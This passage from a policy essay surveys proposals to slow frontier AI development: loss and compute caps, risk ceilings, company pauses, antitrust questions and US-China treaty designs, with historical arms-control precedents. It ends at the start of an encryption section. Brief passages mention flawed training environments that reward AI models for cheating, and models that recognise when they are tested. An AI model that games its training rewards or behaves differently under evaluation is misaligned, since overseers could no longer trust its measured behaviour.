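Kaplan, who replied for Anthropic on December 4, welcomes the data and is eager to work on shared measures, but objects to a limit on loss for three reasons.

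Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, at about 0.876 against 0.90, but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure, because some training changes make the loss worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A company could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice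 that trick but might miss a subtler one.

A limit on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. In reinforcement learning, models train in environments that score their work automatically, and a faulty environment can reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

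Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss misses progress outside pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models with the same loss and found that newer ones were still gaining capability about half as fast as the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, and companies left with no other way to improve their models would probably put more effort into post-training. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 might therefore have slowed progress very little in that time.

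Companies' loss figures are also hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens in its own way and tests its models on its own data. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 76. If the first model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second splits it into 130, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.58, and the second seems to have crossed the limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic's models would look too advanced because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Regulators could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble fairly easily.

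Larsen and colleagues still favour Pachocki's limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, a condition his post does not include. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues also think post-training alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the limit would come too late to prevent this, the most important step, but it could still slow later development.

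Limits could use capability scores instead. Lifland and colleagues suggest using the Epoch index to adjust compute rules, with some private tests that companies cannot train for. Such scores reflect gains from reinforcement learning, but a company could submit a model before its last round of training and improve it afterwards. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Combining loss and capability scores would make the limits harder to game, because a company would have to hide its progress in both.

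### A ceiling on assessed risk

Most supporters of pacing want to limit danger, and compute, waiting times and loss are only proxies for it. Lifland and colleagues therefore consider a direct limit on risk the ideal rule. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would forbid work whose estimated risk exceeded, for example, 1% a month.

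This would give companies good incentives. A developer that used safer training methods would get a lower risk score, even if those methods were ten times less efficient. It could also advance quickly when the evidence for safety was strong, and then use the better models for safety research.

The example limit of 1% risk a month is less strict than it looks, because it compounds to 11% over a year and 70% over ten years. A lasting rule would need a much lower ceiling. Assessors would also lack the known failure rates that aviation regulators rely on, and even METR's review of Anthropic's risk report ended in a best guess. A company could search for a lenient assessor, or build its case on optimistic assumptions that nobody could disprove. Lifland and colleagues also warn that a malicious or incompetent government could more easily misuse a subjective standard.

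Amodei wants a related rule that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Lifland prefers compute caps for now, because officials can count chips more reliably than they can judge an argument about safety. His preference seems right while the science of risk assessment is this weak. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as also wanting to keep existing liability law, so that a company that followed every rule but failed to take reasonable care would still have to pay for the harm it caused.

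### What builds up behind a limit

A company that slows one part of AI development to comply with a rule can usually speed up quickly if it stops complying. Under a compute cap, it could move its chips back to capabilities research at once, and raising that work's share of compute from 15% to 66% would more than quadruple the compute available for it. Under a waiting period, the company would already have the stronger model. Under a limit on loss or a cap on training runs, it would have built up unused methods. If those methods tripled efficiency each year, two years' worth would let the company train as if it had nine times the compute.

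Larsen and colleagues note that unused methods can also leak to competitors or thieves, so they would limit research on pretraining methods as well. In reply to the general worry about a reserve of unused methods, they argue that it does net harm only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the time gained beforehand. Governments can also lift a limit gradually, but only if they are strong enough to control the end of the slowdown, when companies would have the most to gain from going fast.

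### What companies have done

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

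The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of these steps and of the stronger proposals:

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
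| 15% cap on capabilities compute | About a year | An intelligence explosion |

Delaying the run by six weeks slows development by only a few days because the company continues its research in the meantime and starts the run with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this slowdown. The wait has more effect because it slows the research itself, though the estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress. All these forecasts are very uncertain and come from a group that wants a pause. But the difference between days and a year is large enough to remain even if the forecasts are off by a good deal.

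OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its co-founder Greg Brockman wrote on November 30 that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". According to The Rupture Brief, their essay names no outside body that verified this. Without outside verification, competitors have little reason to pause too, which is why Larsen and Dean think audited compute reports would help nearly every form of pacing.

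### Antitrust law

A company can legally slow its own work, but agreeing with competitors to slow down could be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to unreasonably limit what they sell, and customers could argue that a joint slowdown gives them worse products for their money. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

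On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

Public statements alone look like a weak basis for the claim. American courts usually want evidence of an agreement, and the law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation. A formal version of Pachocki's "common limits" would be riskier, because competitors would be promising each other not to build better products. Good intentions might not protect them, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public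 from unsafe engineering. Altman has linked the discussion of loss to the White House accord, but a voluntary accord does not suspend antitrust law.

Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and common units of measurement, but it would give less protection to a joint promise to stop training. A law that set the limit itself would largely remove the antitrust problem, since each company would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with its competitors.

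### Whether slowing down at home helps China

The most common objection to a domestic limit is that Chinese companies would keep going. Lifland and colleagues reply that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and thieves would have worse algorithms and models to steal. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports the three chip bills that senators may add to the annual defence bill.

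Both replies are fairly strong for a slowdown of a few months. Chinese companies depend partly on American models and have far fewer chips. But a long American slowdown would give them time to catch up and then make their own discoveries. A 15% cap is supposed to gain about a year, roughly four times the 93-day lag of the best Chinese open-weight model. American companies' unreleased models and larger stock of chips probably make their real lead longer than 93 days, but hardly long enough to cover the many years Lifland thinks alignment needs. A slowdown of that length would require China to slow down too.

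## Agreements between states

If the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, according to Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These estimates are for reaching the current frontier, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how far that is from superintelligence.

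### What each side has to confirm

Two governments may both prefer a joint stop to a race and still race, because neither can tell whether the other has stopped. Suppose a deal is worth B to a government, compared with racing, and losing to a cheat would cost it L. If p is the chance that the rival cheats and succeeds, the government does better inside the deal when

(1 − *p*) × B > *p* × L, or *p* < B ÷ (B + L).

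If L is nine times B, *p* has to be below 10%. So even a government that was certain to cheat would be an acceptable partner if the others could catch and stop it more than nine times in ten.

They would have to do so early enough to matter:

time to detect + time to respond < time the cheat needs to succeed.

In arms control, a state's breakout time is how long it would take to develop a prohibited capability after it starts breaking an agreement. Before it stops developing restricted AI, each side has to confirm that the other's known data centres do only permitted work and that no large stock of chips is missing. It also needs some assurance that the other's researchers are not secretly finding methods that shorten the breakout time, and that it could still act if it discovered a violation.

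### Four designs

MIRI's draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project's year-by-year scenario of what it thinks governments should do, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines an international inspection agency with an agreement about who may buy advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on the threat of sabotage, which does not require a treaty.

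| | MIRI treaty | Plan A | Agency and chip agreement | Threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States and China lead; all states can join | United States and China, then other states with big AI programmes or a part in making chips | United States and its allies, probably without China | None; it works between any states able to sabotage each other |
| Trigger | Training above 10^24 FLOP, undeclared clusters or banned research | Undeclared chips, or AI above a shared capability ceiling | A state fails to meet the agency's standards | One state's bid to dominate through AI |
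| Checks | Inspectors at every cluster above 16 H100s, interviews, intelligence | Audited data centres, published research, intelligence | Company documents, remote monitoring, later inspections | Mainly espionage |
| Penalties | Sanctions and loss of chips; sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | Destruction of computing power built since the deal | No more advanced chips | Cyberattacks, then possibly strikes on data centres |
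| Exit | 12 months' notice and surrender of large clusters | The computing power built since the deal is forfeit | A state that leaves loses its chip supply until it complies again | There is nothing to leave |

### MIRI's draft treaty

Under the draft, a council of the United States and China would have final authority and could act only when both agreed, so neither country could loosen a limit alone. A technical body would run the system day to day. In an emergency, its head could tighten a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

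Developers could train models below 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to hand over their code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval for the run from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Further training of models that predate the treaty would be capped lower, at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, many with open weights, so governments could not stop people from using them but could try to limit how much people improved them.

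Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, states would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility. They would then update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Scher and colleagues say small clusters would be challenging to find, and suggest that negotiators could start with the largest sites and then move to smaller ones, although this would give a state that cheats more time to hide chips.

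The treaty has no end date. Governments might lift the limits once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and broadly agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. In the authors' view, a five-year pause might reduce the risk a lot but might also be too short, and ending a long pause early is easier than extending a short one.

A member could withdraw with a year's notice. During that year it would have to move its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to places the council had approved, or destroy them, and other states could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would make leaving nearly pointless for a small country. The United States or China would probably refuse to give up its chips, and the draft offers no peaceful way to force either country to comply. The paper mentions stronger options,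 such as switches in both countries' clusters that would let each permanently shut down the other's, but the draft does not include them.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The first steps of Plan A resemble MIRI's. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, countries would declare their computing power and stop all new training, while existing models would stay available to customers. After long negotiations, training would resume under joint rules. The two governments would tell chip factories to sell only to licensed customers, trace older chips through sales records, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each other's auditors could visit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed to the scenario, expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to prepare. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a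 July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

From there the plans diverge. In Plan A, companies keep building stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as able as the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres, use other models to monitor them, and put them to work on alignment research until people are confident enough to go further. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers", and the scenario's economy roughly doubles every year.

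Developers would also have to publish their training methods and what happens in their research clusters, though customers' conversations would stay private. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *total research transparency would be nice* supports such disclosure because people could learn which practices are frightening and stop them. Openness would also let Chinese and smaller companies catch up, which is intended, since it would prevent one project from gaining an overwhelming lead.

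MIRI's draft would ban the publication of many of the same methods. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open research could lead someone to an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The project replied that Plan A includes serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. One contributor to the scenario would prefer to let algorithms improve and restrict the supply of computing power much more heavily, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Which approach is safer depends on how much good methods help people with few chips. If most gains appear only at large scale, openness adds little risk, but over several decades even small gains for small groups would add up.

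The most unusual part of Plan A is its protection against the deal collapsing. Computing power would keep growing during the deal, so if it broke down, Kokotajlo expects the race to restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, that growth would take two and a half to five years. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains when this is a strong objection. To someone who thinks an ordinary race would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster race is not much worse. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion of AI progress, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, a failed deal could be far more dangerous than no deal.

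One proposed remedy is to make sure that computing power built after the deal does not survive if the deal collapses. Each country would hold switches that could destroy the other's new chips, or both would put new data centres in third countries. In Kokotajlo's example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without bombing its homeland.

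This arrangement would become harder to accept every year. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37 because AI does most of the other work. By then, a Chinese switch that disabled American data centres would stop much of the American economy. This threat should discourage cheating, but it would also give each government a strong reason to disable the switches in secret, and give hackers a very valuable target.

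*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half a deal, because it has no procedures for making decisions. The plan explains how each country would see what the other was doing, but not how they would decide whether to raise the ceiling if Chinese officials thought a new model was safe and American officials disagreed. Under MIRI's draft, the limit would stay where it is. A similar default would suit Plan A, though a government that felt held back for years might leave. The authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

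### An inspection agency that controls access to chips

In September 2024, when most progress still seemed to come from larger training runs, Belfield proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN secretary-general and the Pope had both supported this idea in 2023. The agency would set safety standards, check that companies and data centres met them, and help poorer countries benefit from AI. It would start by having government testing centres compare results, and only later send inspectors into data centres.

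Members would back the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which they would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found to be complying. A state that fell short would lose its supply and could regain it by fixing the problem. It could not rely on a stockpile for long, because chips go out of date within a few years. Only a few governments would need to take part at first, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield notes that each item on the list of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have no more than three.

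He thinks China would probably stay out, given its hostility to American export controls and the allies' fear of Chinese spying. The design therefore does not deal with the main rival, but it could still prevent a third country from becoming a "compute haven", where companies go to avoid other countries' rules. The MIRI treaty applies the same pressure by denying AI chips to states that do not join.

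Belfield also expects complaints from big buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip production and research into methods that need fewer chips. He replied that smuggling appeared to be small and that a full Chinese supply chain was years or decades away. Later estimates of hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips have weakened his claim about smuggling. But unlike a blanket ban, the agreement would give buyers a legal way to obtain chips.

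### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals can restrain each other without signing an agreement. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state aggressively tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and escalate to missile strikes on a data centre. To keep a crisis under control, states would make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and be more open about their projects.

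The threat of sabotage can restrain a government that would never accept inspectors. But it depends on each side knowing what would provoke an attack, and a "bid for dominance" is much vaguer than a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic counts, and would have only a heavily redacted report to help them decide. If the change is gradual, they may never find a clear moment to act. Sabotage also destroys hardware more reliably than knowledge, since copies of the weights may survive elsewhere. A strike on the territory of a nuclear power could also start a major war.

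The first two plans contain the same threat in a more orderly form. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz describes Plan A's destruction of computing power as a version of Hendrycks's idea. MIRI's draft lets members sabotage or bomb a project when they have credible evidence that it is aimed at superintelligence. An attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and could not occupy territory. The council would review the attack afterwards. Members would also promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack, but the United States or China would find that promise very hard to keep after an attack on its own soil.

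### A secret project under the first two plans

The AI Futures Project thinks searchers would fail to find 1.5% of a country's chips. If China signed one of these agreements and hid that share of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025, its secret project would have about 30,000. The United States could hide more.

Under the MIRI treaty, the first chance to catch the project comes when China submits its chip register, within 120 days. American officials would compare the register with manufacturers' sales records. If a Chinese company had bought chips openly, officials would see that they were missing from the register. Smuggled chips would be harder to detect, because the sales records would lead to a buyer in another country who no longer had them.

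Next, American intelligence agencies would look for the site. A single site with 30,000 H100s would draw about 42 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be very difficult to find. China would therefore do better to scatter the chips over about 30 sites of 1,000 each. To train a model across them, it would need engineers skilled in distributed training, a research topic the treaty bans. Inspectors would interview people with those skills and track their jobs, and any of these engineers could report the project and claim asylum abroad for themselves and their families.

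If suspicion grew, the United States could ask for a challenge inspection, which would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. This is the weakest part of the draft, because the council has to approve the inspection by consensus and China, as a member, could veto an inspection of its own site. A veto would look very suspicious, but American officials would still have to choose between waiting and moving straight to sanctions or sabotage. Letting either country order an inspection of the other, up to the draft's limit of 20 a year, would fix this.

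At 40% of their peak speed, the hidden chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in about a day and 10^26 in a little over three months. The treaty gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A run of 10^24 would finish before then, but one of 10^26 could be stopped if somebody noticed it in the first couple of months. In a full year the project could perform about 4 × 10^26 operations, less than half the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. It would need several years, or much better methods, to move far beyond models that existed before the treaty. However, any lead it gained would last because everyone else would have stopped.

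Under Plan A, the same sales records and intelligence agencies might expose the project, but the plan assumes that it survives. It relies on the legal projects having about 66 times as much computing power and continuing to advance, so that China's secret team would fall behind even if it copied everything they published. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that the team would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan aims to finish by about 2040. If the United States learned of the project, it could trigger switches that destroy China's newer declared data centres. The hidden chips would have no such switch, so the punishment would damage the legal economy and leave the secret project running until someone located it.

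Both answers depend on the secret team not making a sudden discovery. In the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's article, a reader asked what would happen if the team developed a brain-like design that needed far less computing power. The reply was that such leaps have been rare, and that Plan A gives no particular reason to expect more of them. That is reasonable for a few years but less reassuring for several decades. The example also counts only the chips China had at the end of 2025. If governments signed in 2028 or 2029, as Plan A imagines, 1.5% could be several times as many chips.

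A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a worse case, in which both governments learn of an extremely efficient algorithm and keep it secret. Each could then run a superintelligence on a small hidden cluster without the other noticing. No check in either plan would reliably find such a cluster. The deal would hold only if both governments feared losing control of AI enough to forgo the algorithm, even if the other might use it.

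### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No two states have agreed to limit AI training. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, a real danger after the break-ins of 2026, but it does not require either side to disclose what it is building.

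Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement appeared in none of the written statements from the talks. When President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their published summaries. A spoken promise still has some diplomatic value, but the next administration can easily forget it, and other countries cannot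 hold either government to unpublished wording.

Scher and colleagues outline a route to their treaty, and the United States and China are still near its start. The two leaders would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Officials would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs. The two countries would negotiate limits only after that. They have announced a channel from the second stage but have not published the declaration from the first.

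States have mostly used the United Nations to create forums for discussing AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can restrict developers. The following month Michael Kratsios of the White House told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. These positions make a UN body with powers over American data centres unlikely, but they do not rule out a bilateral deal.

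On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to write the text, though the United States had suggested taking five to reach a nonbinding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules, and the conference did not decide whether these would be binding. The rules would cover how armed forces use AI, not how companies develop it. The slow pace is discouraging for anyone hoping that a large multilateral conference could limit AI training in time.

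### Whether a deal would favour China

Washington may reject the very terms that would persuade Beijing to sign. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that Plan A gives China access to American algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The plan's supporters partly agree. Astral Codex Ten says an "enforced tie" gives China a reason to accept, since it is behind, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among their treaty's drawbacks.

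Supporters of an agreement between the United States and China argue that the American lead in AI is worth less than it seems, because building superintelligence first is no advantage if either country might lose control of it. By most public measures, the lead is also only a few months. This argument will persuade officials who already fear losing control of AI. Officials who mainly fear Chinese power, however, would be giving up a visible advantage for protection against a danger they doubt, even with better inspections.

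Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China as well. American officials would also learn whether the rules worked before negotiating over them. But they would have less to offer in the negotiation, because China would already be benefiting from the American slowdown.

An authoritarian government might also find it easier to cheat. An American engineer who discovered a secret laboratory could go to a journalist, a court or Congress, while a Chinese engineer would risk prison for doing the same. Checks that depend on people are therefore likely to catch more American violations than Chinese ones. MIRI's draft offers whistleblowers asylum and bans retaliation against them, and each country would keep using its own spies. These measures reduce the imbalance but do not remove it, so an American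 president would have good reason to insist on strong physical checks of chips and data centres before signing.

### Power for two governments

Every other country would have cause to resent these plans. Under MIRI's draft, the council can amend the treaty as soon as its members agree. Other countries in the treaty may attend a review conference every three years and make recommendations, but they have no vote, so the terms could change without their consent after they join. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips and could face attack if they built large clusters of their own. In Plan A, other countries are "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" that follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth.

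MIRI defends this on practical grounds. The United States and China have most of the frontier developers, and a council of two can change a threshold much faster than a conference of 190 states. The council could also admit more members. This is a decent argument for starting with two states but a poor one for letting them rewrite the rules forever, particularly as both would gain from keeping others dependent on their AI.

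Some smaller states could bargain for more. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan each control a step in making AI chips, and neither plan can track new chips without their help. China does not accept Taiwan as a state that can sign treaties, so Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and let inspectors in, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. India, Brazil and most African countries have no comparable leverage. Their governments would have to decide whether a promise of shared benefits from Washington and Beijing was worth giving up the right to build frontier AI themselves.

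## How long limits on other technologies have lasted

Nobody knows how long an agreement to limit AI would last, because no states have signed one. But governments have tried to limit other dangerous technologies since the 1940s, with results ranging from the near-elimination of a family of chemicals to a weapons ban that one of its sponsors secretly broke from the start.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1946 a US State Department committee proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. The committee had also considered leaving the plants in national hands and sending inspectors, but it concluded that inspection alone offered "no prospect of security" because it took too little account of national rivalry (quoted in Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, 2024).

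The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the UN in June. His version barred governments from vetoing the punishment of a violator and let the United States keep its bombs until the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the plan that December. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

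The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. Five states that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency in return for help with civilian nuclear power. When the treaty's initial 25-year term ended in 1995, its members extended it indefinitely. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today.

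India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War because they had been visiting only the sites Iraq declared. Governments then drew up a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but members may decline to adopt it. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite sanctions. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" often cite this weak enforcement, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Emery-Xu and colleagues credit the treaty's success less to inspectors than to the superpowers, which protected states that complied and threatened states that did not.

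Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals through separate treaties. Under START, signed in 1991, they calculated warhead totals by counting missiles and assigning each type a set number of warheads. New START, in force from 2011, limited deployed warheads directly, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Each side could deploy 1,550. Each gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers, and inspectors from the other side could then arrive at a base at short notice, pick a missile and count its warheads. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records that each country made all 18 permitted inspections in 2011.

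The inspections lasted nine years. Both governments halted them in 2020 because of COVID-19, Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended its part in the treaty over American support for Ukraine. After that the United States could no longer confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. American officials thought Russia might have exceeded the limit slightly during parts of 2024.

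New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a treaty cap on strategic weapons for the first time since 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calculates that both could nearly double their deployed forces by fully loading every missile and bomber, though it considers this highly unlikely. President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump wants a deal that includes China. China has little reason to accept one, since it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks,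 but did not promise any steps towards limits.

The treaties still achieved a great deal while they lasted. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now, and a government would have to pay to rebuild the dismantled ones. A limit on AI would have less lasting effect after it expired, because chips and methods would probably have kept improving while it was in force.

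### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that administered it. From about 1973 it was also building a huge secret weapons programme, much of it under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments suspected violations but had no right to inspect, and they learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

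The Soviet Union, and then Russia, violated the Biological Weapons Convention for its first 17 years in force, and nobody was punished. Members negotiated an inspection system from 1995 to 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose American companies' secrets. AI companies could make the same two objections to inspections of their data centres.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed them under the supervision of inspectors. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after a deadline that had already been extended. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. Britain blamed Russian agents for a nerve-agent poisoning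 in Salisbury in 2018. Any member may demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the convention's first 25 years, apparently out of caution.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks this convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as the strongest precedents for binding, inspected limits on AI. That is fair as far as the inspections go, but *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives a reason for caution. Chemical and biological weapons are unreliable and hard to control, and armies can do most of the same things with conventional weapons, so they gave up less by accepting limits than they would with AI.

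### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had to stop nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, with a fund to help the poorer countries pay for the change. Members report their own production and restrict trade with non-members. They can also tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, without ratifying a new treaty. A regulator would need similar power to keep lowering a compute threshold.

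Governments have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals listed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. It helped that a few companies made most of them and that the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements.

Scientists can also check compliance by sampling the air, which no government can prevent. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Scientists took more than five years to notice the cheating. That delay was tolerable for a harm that builds up slowly, but it would be far too long for detecting a secret AI project.

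### Encryption

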